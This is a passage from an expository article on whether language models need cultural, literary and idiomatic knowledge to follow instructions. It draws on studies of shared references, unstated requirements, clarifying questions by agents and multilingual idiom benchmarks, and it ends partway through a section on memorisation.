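# Do language models need cultural and literary knowledge to follow instructions?

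## How a shared reference works in an instruction

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people encounter one as a chat assistant that writes a summary, a letter or some code when they type an instruction. People rely on shared knowledge when they instruct each other, and they do the same with models. They tell the model not to beat around the bush, or ask for a wedding toast in the manner of P. G. Wodehouse, and expect it to understand.

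A *shared reference* is a phrase whose meaning in an instruction depends on something the writer and reader both know, such as a play, a film, a comedy sketch or a custom. An *allusion* is a shared reference that points to a particular work or event, often without naming it. An *idiom* is a fixed phrase whose meaning a reader can't work out from its words alone.

Whether a model needs the knowledge behind such phrases to follow an instruction depends partly on what the phrase does in the instruction and partly on what the model learned from its training text. The evidence is fragmentary, with some from experiments on prompts and some from models trained on a restricted range of text.

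### Three uses of a reference

Hirsch (1987), in *The Decline of Literate Knowledge*, gives the example of his father, who worked in the commodity trade and would write "There is a tide" to colleagues without further explanation. The words come from a passage in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* about seizing a favourable moment. Colleagues who remembered the play understood that they should buy or sell at once, and why. Anyone who didn't know the passage would have understood only the literal words.

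Without the reference, there would be no instruction here. The same is true of an idiom in the part of a sentence that tells the reader what to do. In "Put the Leeds contract on ice and let the client know," "put on ice" means "postpone," and a reader who misses the idiom will do the wrong thing or nothing.

In other instructions, the task is clear without the reference, which specifies what the result should be like. Given "Write a leaving speech for Dana in the style of Jane Austen", a reader who knows nothing about Austen can still write a leaving speech, but not the one the writer had in mind. Such failures are easy to miss because the result is still usable.

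A reference can also be decorative, adding no information about the task. "Winter is coming, so please sort these invoices by date" opens with a line from *Game of Thrones*, but someone who has never heard of the series will sort the invoices just as well. The line may still change what a model writes, even if the model doesn't understand the reference, because the model predicts each word from all the preceding text.

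The same phrase can serve in any of these ways. If Hirsch's father had written "There is a tide, so sell the copper today", the phrase from Shakespeare would have been decoration. So if an experiment adds decorative references to prompts and the answers don't change, the result is little evidence about instructions in which the reference conveys the task.

### Interpretation as inference

The Rational Speech Act framework, a family of mathematical models of conversation that goes back to work by Frank and Goodman in 2012, makes the role of shared knowledge exact. In these models, as *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains, the listener reasons backwards: for each thing the speaker might have meant, how likely would the speaker have been to pick these words? *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) states the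 listener's rule as a form of Bayes's theorem. For instructions it becomes:

P(task | words) ∝ P(words | task) × P(task)

P(task) is the probability of a candidate task before the reader considers the phrase, given the rest of the prompt and what people usually want. P(words | task) is the probability that a writer who wanted that task would use those words. The reader multiplies the two for each candidate, then scales the results to add up to 1.

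Frank and Goodman give an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who may use only one word says "blue", which literally fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. The listener can learn more by considering what else the speaker could have said. A speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object, but no single word fits only the blue square. If speakers choose words in proportion to how well each one singles out the object, the listener should put a probability of 0.6 on the blue square.

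Now an invented instruction. An engineer asks a model to "write the outage notice like the Dead Parrot sketch", meaning the Monty Python routine in which a customer tries to return a dead parrot and the shopkeeper insists that it is resting. Say there are four readings, each with a probability of 0.25 at the start:

- a notice that maintains, more and more absurdly, that the server is only resting (the intended one);
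- a notice with a parrot as its mascot;
- a short, gloomy notice;
- an ordinary notice with a joke at the end.

Suppose a reader who knows the sketch considers the phrase 16 times as likely under the intended reading as under each of the other three. The intended reading then has a weight of 16 × 0.25 = 4 and the others have 0.25 each, so the probability of the intended reading rises from 0.25 to 4/4.75, or about 0.84. A reader who doesn't know the sketch has no reason to think the phrase is more likely under one reading than another, so the probability stays at 0.25.

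The 16 is made up, and 0.25 is a little low for a reader who doesn't know the sketch, since the word "sketch" itself suggests comedy. The example is more useful for showing how the benefit of knowing the sketch depends on P(task). Suppose the engineer had also written "keep insisting that the server is fine, it's just resting", and this alone had raised the probability of the intended reading to 0.9. Knowing the sketch would then raise it to about 0.99, so the gap between the two readers would shrink from 0.59 to 0.09. A test of whether models need a reference therefore has to use a prompt that doesn't otherwise reveal the intended reading.

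A model may also understand exactly what the engineer wants and still write an outage notice that isn't funny. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, point out that tests of cultural knowledge often check whether a model recognises a predefined meaning, which leaves open whether it can explain how a reference works in a particular text. Writing a funny notice presumably takes something closer to that ability to explain.

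### What pretraining and instruction tuning contribute

A language model learns who says what, and why, from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) over an enormous body of text so that the actual next piece of text becomes more probable. Text in which people quote the parrot sketch tends to continue in certain ways, and a model that predicts those continuations well has learned something about what the sketch stands for. Pretraining is therefore the obvious source for P(words | task). But pretraining alone does not make a model an assistant. Given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a model fresh from pretraining may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", because the text it was trained on also includes lists of requests.

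Instruction tuning trains a model, after pretraining, on examples of instructions and good responses. It raises the probability of the good response given the instruction, so the model learns to respond to a request by carrying it out. The examples could also teach references, but there are few of them compared with the pretraining text. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses a set of 1,030.

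Hewitt and colleagues found that even these pairs contain more than a model needs. They trained Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, on the responses alone, without the instructions. A judging model preferred its answers to those of a normally tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The judge preferred the untuned model's answers only 2.4% of the time. Training only on poems still gave about 23%, and the poem-trained model would write a recipe when asked for one. Even before tuning, the model assigned a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to a response to another instruction in 80% of cases. Models seem to learn most of the link between request and answer in pretraining. Developers now often mix instruction data into pretraining, which could explain these results, but a second model whose developers had not deliberately done so behaved much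 the same.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures how pretraining and post-training contribute to instruction following. It reports the best scores found for Olmo3-7B at several stages of training on IFEval, a test of instructions whose fulfilment a program can check. Starting from random parameters, the best score was 26.6%. After pretraining it was 68.5%, but reaching it took about three megabytes of added material. After post-training, which covers instruction tuning and the stages that follow it, about a kilobyte was enough to get close to the model's best score. Part of that last change may be an artefact, since the post-training data included training material for the same test. IFEval also does not test shared cultural references, and the rise from 26.6% to 68.5% reflects all of pretraining,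 so the results do not show how much cultural knowledge contributed.

*The Culture Funnel* (2026) reports one unsuccessful attempt to add cultural knowledge to a model through further tuning. Tuning on the cultural portion of a general dataset changed scores on two cultural benchmarks by +0.2 and −0.8 points, and lowered the score on a mathematics test by 5 points. The paper also cites earlier work in which carefully curated data did help, so this result covers only one low-effort method.

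Besides making a model more polite, post-training can change how well its answers use the information it holds. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what simple classifiers could decode from models' internal states with what the models answered. When asked whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, models held the relevant information but didn't use it in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the task was to judge whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several untuned models had got wrong. If references behave like this, a model that misreads the parrot notice may still know the sketch, so its wrong answer is weak evidence of missing knowledge.

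### Common ground between people, and with a model

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes *common ground* as "mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs, and mutual assumptions". Two people may both know the parrot sketch, but neither can safely allude to it without some reason to think the other knows it too. According to *Common ground*, a chapter of Herbert Clark's 1996 book *Using Language*, a fact is common ground for a group when some basis indicates the fact, every member is aware of that basis, and the basis shows each member that the others are aware of it too. When Clark and his son look at a shell on the beach, they have such a basis for the shell's being there but a poor one for its age.

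Strangers have no shared history, so they infer what they both know from the communities they share. One classical music enthusiast who meets another assumes that both know what a minor key is. Clark lists literature learned in school among the things adult Americans assume each other know, along with politicians, film stars and football teams. People are good at judging what others in their community know. In experiments by Fussell and Krauss that Clark describes, Columbia University students rated how recognisable 15 public figures would be to fellow students, and their ratings correlated at 0.95 with how many students could name each face. But the students' own knowledge biased their ratings. Those who could name General Alexander Haig thought he was much easier to recognise than the other students did.

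A language model has no nationality, schooling or hobbies from which a user could guess what it knows. Users probably judge by what they know themselves, and people overestimate how much of their own knowledge others share.

People repair wrong guesses about a reference by checking ("the Python one?"). *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports a 2024 comparison in which models were 77.5% less likely than people to include such checks and acknowledgements in dialogue, and often presumed common ground instead. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) questions whether mutual knowledge is the right aim between people and models, since a model can appear to agree by repeating the user's wording. For a single instruction, it may be enough that the model has the knowledge and the user is right to count on it.

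Researchers have also tested whether models use shared references themselves, with versions of *Dixit*, a game in which a player gives a clue that should lead some but not all of the other players to a picture. Kommers, Mihai and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models*, had experts rate how much cultural knowledge each clue required on a scale from 1 to 3. Human clues averaged 1.82, while clues from two mid-sized open models averaged 1.15, even though the prompt had asked for figurative language. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, gave two copies of a model the same set of stories. When the researchers told the copies that they shared the stories, some models gave 30–50% fewer overly obvious clues. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 shared the stories with a different model, Gemini-2.5-Pro. GPT-5 used them in 93% of its clues when the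 researchers told it that the other model had them too, and in 20% when they did not. These studies test only whether models write allusions, and a model that never writes them might still understand the ones it reads.

### Cultural literacy and the baseball study

Hirsch turned the idea of shared background into a programme for schools. *The Essential Elements of Literacy* (Hirsch, 1987) defines *cultural literacy* as "the network of information that all competent readers possess" and places it between what everybody knows and what only specialists know. The best evidence in the essay is an experiment by Richard Anderson and others with two letters of similar length and difficulty, one about an Indian wedding and one about an American wedding. Indian readers read the letter about the Indian wedding quickly and accurately but did poorly on the other, and American readers did the reverse.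 Hirsch adds that the necessary knowledge is usually hazy, such as a rough idea of who somebody was. Hirsch also drew up a list of what literate Americans know, and critics objected that it reflected only the dominant culture.

The most cited experiment on the power of background knowledge tested knowledge of baseball rather than literature. In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, Recht and Leslie (1988) chose 64 pupils aged about 12 to 14 and sorted them into four groups of 16 by reading ability and knowledge of baseball. Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning, re-enacted it by moving wooden players around a model field, and retold it. The researchers counted how many of the text's 197 small units of meaning each pupil recalled and how many of 40 moves each got right.

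| Group | Units recalled (of 197) | Correct moves (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Good readers, high baseball knowledge | 131.5 | 31.4 |
| Poor readers, high baseball knowledge | 113.8 | 27.5 |
| Good readers, low baseball knowledge | 68.4 | 18.8 |
| Poor readers, low baseball knowledge | 48.4 | 13.9 |

Poor readers who knew baseball remembered far more than good readers who did not. Good readers scored higher at both levels of baseball knowledge, but the effect of reading ability was not statistically significant. With 16 pupils to a group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also could not assign baseball knowledge at random, so the groups differed in other ways (13 of the 16 good readers who knew little about baseball were girls, compared with 6 of the 16 good readers who knew a lot). The larger limitation is that the study tested pupils' memory of a text about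 baseball rather than their ability to follow an instruction that merely mentioned it.

### Three claims that people run together

The broadest claim is that models need general knowledge. Education Next's *Three Voices for English Knowledge* illustrates it with two sentences: "He just got a new puppy. His landlord is angry." Readers connect the two because they know about puppies, carpets and landlords, and writers leave such facts out because readers already know them. The claim is hard to dispute, and the baseball study supports a version of it for knowledge of a particular subject.

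A narrower claim is that models need cultural knowledge, the sort that members of one society take for granted and outsiders lack. The wedding letters are evidence that people need it. In their scoring, Kommers and colleagues usefully distinguish clues that need only general competence in English, clues that need widely shared knowledge, such as a major religious story, and clues that need niche knowledge, such as a line from one film. One clue in their data, "Colors of the wind", looks like plain description to anyone who does not know the song from *Pocahontas*, so they would not notice that they had missed a reference.

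The narrowest claim is that models need novels, plays and poems in their training text. The puppy and wedding examples don't support it. "There is a tide" supports it only weakly, because a colleague could have learned the line from a dictionary of quotations, and a model could get a rough idea of *Julius Caesar* from an encyclopedia or a student's essay. If the works themselves matter, they most likely matter when a reference specifies the result, because a description of Austen's style conveys much less of it than her novels do.

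People who favour broad training argue that developers should train a model on as wide a range of text as possible, because nobody can list in advance what users will take for granted. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates the software environments in which AI agents work. Its developers added text on law, medicine, finance and current affairs for a related reason: recordings of the tasks could not supply that knowledge.

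People who favour narrow training want to spend a limited budget on the text the job involves. *IKnow* (2025), a method for adapting models to specialist fields, assumes that a new domain requires understanding its entities and how they relate. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. Andrej Karpathy uses the term "cognitive core" for a small model that gives up encyclopedic knowledge for general ability, and advocates of the idea expect the model to look up the knowledge it lacks.

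## How models fill in what an instruction leaves out

An *underspecified instruction* leaves out requirements that the writer cares about. Nearly every instruction is underspecified. For example, someone who asks for a leaving speech for Dana doesn't add that it shouldn't mention Dana's salary. A shared reference, such as "like the Dead Parrot sketch", also relies on the reader to supply what it implies. Experiments on missing requirements are therefore evidence about whether models can supply what people take for granted, although the missing requirements are usually not cultural.

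### Sixty requirements, stated and unstated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured what happens when a prompt leaves out a requirement. They studied three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each task, they listed requirements a user might have. Some came from developers' published prompts. For the rest, the researchers had GPT-4o imagine how an answer could go wrong, or look through the answers of three smaller models and suggest what was missing. Three annotators per task then picked the requirements they thought important, and one vote was enough to keep a suggestion. This produced 20 requirements per task. For example, product descriptions had to be in English, and travel advice had to warn about weather that might interfere with an activity.

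Each prompt stated ten consecutive requirements from a list of 20 and omitted the rest. The researchers shifted the starting point by one each time, wrapping around at the end of the list, so every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. They checked each answer against all 20 requirements, using a short program where possible and otherwise another language model that followed a checking plan. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts agreed with about 95.6% of them.

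Leaving a requirement out of the instruction lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases the model met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, which the researchers count as a successful guess. They tested GPT-4o, the open model Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. o3-mini guessed 44.7% of unstated requirements, which the researchers describe as a 20.2% increase over Llama. This is almost certainly a relative increase, which would put Llama at about 37%.

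The models were best at guessing requirements about format (70.7%), such as opening with a high-level summary or avoiding special characters, though only five of the 60 requirements were about format. They were much worse at requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as the weather warning. Even that figure is too high, because the check counted such a requirement as met whenever the situation didn't arise. The models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' prompts, but only 21.5% of those found by studying other models' errors. Some of that difference is due to the method, since studying errors turns up what models tend to miss.

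A model that correctly guesses an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3 70B, and found that compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements when they were unstated, almost twice the rate for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to write product descriptions that a reader could skim.

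Stating every requirement also causes problems, because models miss more of them when a prompt contains many. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. An automatic search for the best subset to state raised Llama's scores by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. A shared reference might also shorten prompts, because the name of a sketch can replace a long list of instructions about tone, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that.

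### Culture or habits of writing

If a guess draws on culture, it should change for a writer from somewhere else. Most of the successful guesses would stay the same. A summary at the top of a code explanation is as useful in Seoul as in Lyon, and a model can learn to include one without knowing anything about either city. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training teaches models such widely applicable formats. The loss of skimmable descriptions within three months also looks more like a change in trained habits than a loss of knowledge.

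Nothing on the three full lists of requirements depends on a book, a film or a joke, although the travel list includes cultural sensitivity, visa rules and tips on public transport. Some items do require knowledge of the world, such as a warning to the traveller about July weather in China. GPT-4o surely had that knowledge, so when a model leaves the warning out, the more likely explanation is that nothing in the prompt led the model to use it.

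A repeat of the experiment with health advice and lesson plans found the same pattern, though models guessed fewer of the unstated requirements (25.1%). Some of the failures may not be misunderstandings, since a human assistant might well leave out a requirement that only one of three annotators cares about.

### Ten countries and their units

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) built a test in which the unstated requirement depends on where the user comes from. Each conversation in the test ends with a question about a picture, such as "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" The user never says which unit to use, but a French user would expect Celsius and an American user Fahrenheit. Units are easier to test than manners or values because each country has a standard and a program can check the answer.

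The conversations cover users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers wrote each one as a template with two gaps for cues to the user's country. In the thermometer conversation, a customer gives a name and a phone number to a support assistant, so the French version has "Antoine" and a number in the French format. Other cues include newspapers, shops and postcodes. There are 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price, and each comes in six versions:

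- the final question alone;
- a conversation with neutral wording in place of the cues;
- a conversation cut off after the first cue;
- a conversation cut off after the second cue;
- the whole conversation with both cues;
- the neutral conversation with a sentence such as "I am from France" added.

Models had two separate tasks. One was to name the user's country. The other was to answer the question with a number and a unit, and only the unit counted. The prompt for the second task included an explicit instruction to suit the answer to the user's preferences and cultural background.

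Without cues, the models almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and two made it almost perfect. Their choice of unit improved much more slowly and was still less accurate than their choice of country when both cues were present. The rise was slower partly because unit accuracy was already 30–60% without cues, since most of the ten countries use metric units and a model can often be right by default. But that doesn't explain why models that could identify the country almost every time kept choosing the wrong unit.

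People did better. The researchers recruited annotators who had lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous 15 years and asked them to play the assistant. After the researchers removed those who had misunderstood the task, the remaining annotators chose a suitable unit 91.2% of the time. They did so only 75.0% of the time in American conversations included as a control, so people also fall back on defaults.

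Stating the user's country made it trivial for the models to name, and narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama. Even then, Llama 3.2 11B apparently couldn't connect a country with its units. For the other models, part of the difficulty was that clues such as a phone number or a shop affected the answer less than "I am from France" did.

### Having knowledge and using it

Miao and colleagues describe a good answer with a formula that adds up over the countries the user might come from:

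P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | conversation, country) × P(country | conversation)

The last term is the inference about the user, which is like the inference from words to task in the previous section. The term before it is how the answer should vary with the country. Suppose the cues make France 90% likely and the United States 10% likely. A model that gives French users Celsius and American users Fahrenheit should answer in Celsius with probability 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. If the model picks Celsius half the time regardless of the country, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Better inference about the user wouldn't help this second model, because the country doesn't affect which unit it picks.

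The best evidence that the models had the knowledge comes from a change to the prompt. When the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering, the best model in each family that could reason this way chose units at least about as accurately as it had named countries. The conversations had not changed, and neither had the parameters of Google's Gemma, though the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen is a separate model. So at least the best Gemma model must already have been able to recognise the cues and recall the units, but had not been connecting the two. Reasoning without that instruction also helped, but less. Even with the instruction, the smaller Qwen and Gemma models still chose units less accurately than they named countries, so they may be worse at connecting the cues to the units or may lack some of the knowledge.

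The models' defaults also show how loosely the two kinds of knowledge were connected. Given only the final question, most models declined to name a country, and those that named one mostly chose the United States (Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94% of the time). Yet the models preferred metric units, which the United States doesn't use. Prices were the exception, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answering in dollars every time. A search of a large collection of web text found "USD" twice as often as all the other currencies in the test combined. In a small follow-up on prices, the researchers translated conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen3-VL-32B still sometimes answered in dollars, even though the language alone indicated the user's background.

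Units are a modest kind of cultural knowledge that a model could learn from a table. The researchers also asked questions that depend more on custom, such as whether 6 p.m. is "afternoon" or "evening". The models' answers differed more between countries when there were more cues, but these questions have no correct answers to compare them with. In the three models the researchers examined most closely, filling in both cues changed only 6–9% of answers.

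A model that misreads a shared reference may still have the knowledge to understand it, as in Laubrock's results. Asking the model to explain the reference before it starts would be an easy way to check. There is a similar gap between understanding an idiom and using one. This gap may be smaller in current models than in the ones Miao and colleagues tested, since those were small or built for speed, and both size and reasoning helped.

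### Can a clarifying question replace a good guess?

A person who doesn't recognise a reference can ask about it. If models did the same, they could follow instructions with less shared knowledge, but they would interrupt the user more often.

Language models have seldom asked for clarification without being told to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, the newest from 2025, a set of 1,000 factual questions. More than half had several possible readings, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of three films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of cases. This resembles the result on units, but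 the evidence that the models could recognise the ambiguity is weaker, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous.

Newer systems behave similarly on longer jobs. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, models that search the web in many steps and write a report. To see what people leave out, they collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and such an agent. In 176 of 203 cases, the researcher's final query contained information missing from the first one, most often the scope of the question (a period, a place or a population) or the correct technical term. When Wen and colleagues removed the same kinds of information from existing test questions, all three agents they tested, including one built on GPT-5.4, wrote reports that covered less of what the original questions required. The citations were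 about as reliable as before, so a user could receive a well-supported report on a question they didn't mean to ask.

The agents usually showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on. A smaller share of their search terms came from the user's query, and a larger share came from neither the query nor anything they had read. This suggests that they were filling the gap from training, which means relying on P(task) in the inference formula. Reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than the others in three of four comparisons, perhaps because agents are more likely to notice large gaps.

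How much a clarifying question could help depends on what the instruction leaves out. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took the instructions for 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred the goal, the context (practical information such as which data source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do). They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, each in four *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instruction.

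| Missing information | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

An agent can tell when it hasn't been given a goal, but it can finish the job without knowing about a missing rule, so it has little reason to ask. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. In three harnesses they asked in roughly a tenth of the runs with unclear instructions, and in the fourth they asked in about a quarter. The zero in the last row is weak evidence about common sense, because nobody could guess some of these rules without being told.

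In *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with the full instruction, 47% with details removed, and 78% with details removed but questions allowed. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The benefit of asking depended on the type of information missing. Without asking, Claude solved 36.7% of the tasks with a missing constraint and 40.8% of those with a missing input, such as the name of a dataset, and asking raised both rates by more than 40 percentage points. When context was missing, which in this study means jargon, background knowledge and implied requirements, Claude solved 91.7% of the tasks without asking, and asking did not improve that rate.

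That last group is the closest to shared knowledge, and a good guess was enough there. Judging by the percentages, it contained only about a dozen tasks, so the figure is rough. The figure doesn't contradict the low score for context in the table, because Huang and colleagues count data sources as context, while Pu and colleagues count them as inputs. In both studies, agents did badly when the missing information was private to the user. A model can't learn from novels or manuals which of two customer databases a user has in mind.

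*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) focuses on private information of this kind. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without saying how short a stop must be to qualify. Each task had three to five such gaps, and the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. Four leading models of early 2026 solved 67–91% of the tasks when given complete information. With the gaps left in and a tool for asking a person, they solved 1–39%. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61%, though nearly half of its questions were irrelevant. The scoring was strict, since missing one gap was enough to fail a task, but the results do show that giving models a way to ask doesn't ensure that they get the information they need.

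Developers can train models to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking relevant questions, and its questions and success rate both improved, including on a type of task it hadn't trained on. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that interacting with the user improved performance on vague software engineering tasks by up to 74%.

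Questions take up the user's time, however, and asking more often doesn't always help more. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 73%, but they gained about the same amount. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked fewer than half as many questions as it did when the user was sitting alongside, and its score improved less. The timing of the answer matters too. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one at a time. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, largely because the models relied on early assumptions and didn't recover when the details arrived. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result is a reason to ask before starting work rather than after a first attempt.

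*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and models in a game where one player tells another what to build. When an instruction was ambiguous, such as "that but on the other side", the human builders rarely asked what it meant. They acted on their best guess and sorted out any confusion later, while the models sometimes asked straight away.

Allusions pose a further problem because a reader may not notice them. Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" could be harder for an agent than leaving the detail out entirely. The agent confidently picked a file, whereas an omission might have prompted it to ask. An allusion that reads as plain description, like "Colors of the wind", could have the same effect. A model needs enough knowledge to suspect an allusion before it can ask a useful question about it.

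## Idioms and proverbs across languages

Models learn from far more text in some languages than in others, and every language has its own idioms. Researchers can treat this as a rough *natural experiment*, a comparison that arises without an experimenter setting it up. If a model understands an idiom only after reading it many times, it should do worse with Yoruba idioms than with Russian ones, because it has read less Yoruba. The comparison is rough because languages also differ in other ways, and a model can sometimes work out an idiom it has never seen.

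### Catching fish with two hands

The Vietnamese idiom "bắt cá hai tay" literally means "to catch fish with two hands" and describes someone cunning and greedy who wants several things at once. It appears in a test by Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. In the test sentence, people discover that a man has been catching fish with two hands, so both girls break up with him. The model has to say what the phrase means. In rough translation, the options are:

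- a talent for catching fish with both hands;
- a hard-working person who does many things at once;
- catching two fish at the same time;
- cunning behaviour by someone who wants many things.

A model can recall the last answer, without using the detail about the two girls, if its training text explained the idiom or used it often enough. A model that has never seen the idiom can still infer the answer, since two girls are unlikely to leave a man because he fishes well or works hard. A model that does neither may wrongly take the idiom literally and choose one of the fishing answers, which would be correct in a story about a man standing in a river.

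In the inference formula from the first section, P(words | task) comes from recall and P(task) from the surrounding text. Researchers can partly separate the two by removing the surrounding text or telling the model what the idiom means.

### Eighteen languages

MIDI, a dataset by Almheiri and colleagues, has 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. They sorted the languages and dialects into three tiers by how much digital text and institutional support each has. Chinese, Japanese and Russian are in the high tier, and Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic are in the middle tier. The other 12, including Yoruba, Kazakh, Tamil and Egyptian Arabic, are in the low tier.

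Native speakers wrote a sentence for each idiom and corrected a short conversation drafted by GPT-5. When an idiom also made sense literally, they added a sentence and a conversation using the literal meaning. Nine models then answered four-option questions like the one above. They averaged 59% in the high tier, 61% in the middle tier and 50% in the low tier.

The middle tier's lead probably comes from the mix of questions. All of the Chinese idioms have literal versions, but only about half of the Indonesian ones do and none of the Vietnamese ones, and most models find literal uses much harder. Separating the two kinds of question gives a clearer picture:

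| Model | Figurative: high | Figurative: middle | Figurative: low | Literal: high | Literal: middle | Literal: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 40.2% | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.0% | 97.2% | 86.7% | 35.2% | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96.9% | 96.2% | 76.4% | 43.8% | 71.7% | 53.3% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 79.4% | 57.9% | 35.7% | 67.0% | 80.7% | 60.1% |
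| Average of all nine | 76.0% | 64.0% | 55.7% | 42.8% | 55.2% | 44.5% |

On figurative uses, the average score falls with each tier, as expected if exposure matters. The strongest models' scores fall much less than the others'.

A low score could also mean that a model reads the language badly, since the answer options are in that language too. One of the additional tests helps to check this by supplying the context and the idiom's English meaning. In the low tier, Gemma-3 27B identified the figurative meaning 67.3% of the time without any context and 91.2% of the time with both supplied. It could evidently read most of the questions, so it often failed without this help because it didn't know the idiom. Llama-3.1 8B reached only 54.3% in the middle tier even with the meaning supplied, so it probably had trouble with the languages themselves.

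The idioms also differ between languages, and some are easier to guess. The way the questions were written varied too, because GPT-5's drafts in Yoruba, Minangkabau and Emirati Arabic were so poor that the native speakers rewrote nearly all of them.

Conversations were easier than single sentences, with average scores of 59% and 54%, and the gap was about 7 points in the low tier. The extra context probably helped, but the researchers wrote the answer options to fit the conversations, and some literal options may not fit the single sentences as well.

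### Knowing an idiom too well

Native speakers of nine of the languages answered the questions for a random tenth of the idioms and got 94% right. Even with the best commercial model chosen for each language, average accuracy is only 81%, and with the best open model for each, it is 72%.

Most of this gap comes from literal uses. On the same sample, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59% on literal uses, compared with 89% for people, and 95% on figurative uses, where people scored 97%. In Russian, it got 30% of the literal uses right, compared with 98% for people. So the questions were clear enough for people to answer, and the model could usually interpret the idioms, but it applied the figurative meaning to phrases that were meant literally.

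When Almheiri and colleagues removed the context and offered only the figurative and the literal meaning, Gemini chose the figurative one 89.7% of the time. Mixtral, which did best of the nine models on literal uses, chose it about half the time. Defaulting to the figurative meaning is reasonable if people mostly use these phrases figuratively. MIDI has almost as many literal questions as figurative ones, so its overall scores probably understate how well models handle idioms in everyday text. Some models may also have treated "What does the phrase mean?" as a request for the dictionary definition, although the prompt included an instruction to use the context.

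The same mistake could matter when a model follows instructions. "Put the Leeds contract on ice" means to postpone the contract, while "Put the champagne on ice" means to chill the bottle. Having read the idiom more often helps a model understand the first instruction, but may make it more likely to read the second figuratively.

### How much is recall?

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) collected 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They asked four models to choose each idiom's meaning from five options. A model got credit only if it chose correctly three times, with the options in a different order each time. Random guessing would achieve this less than 1% of the time.

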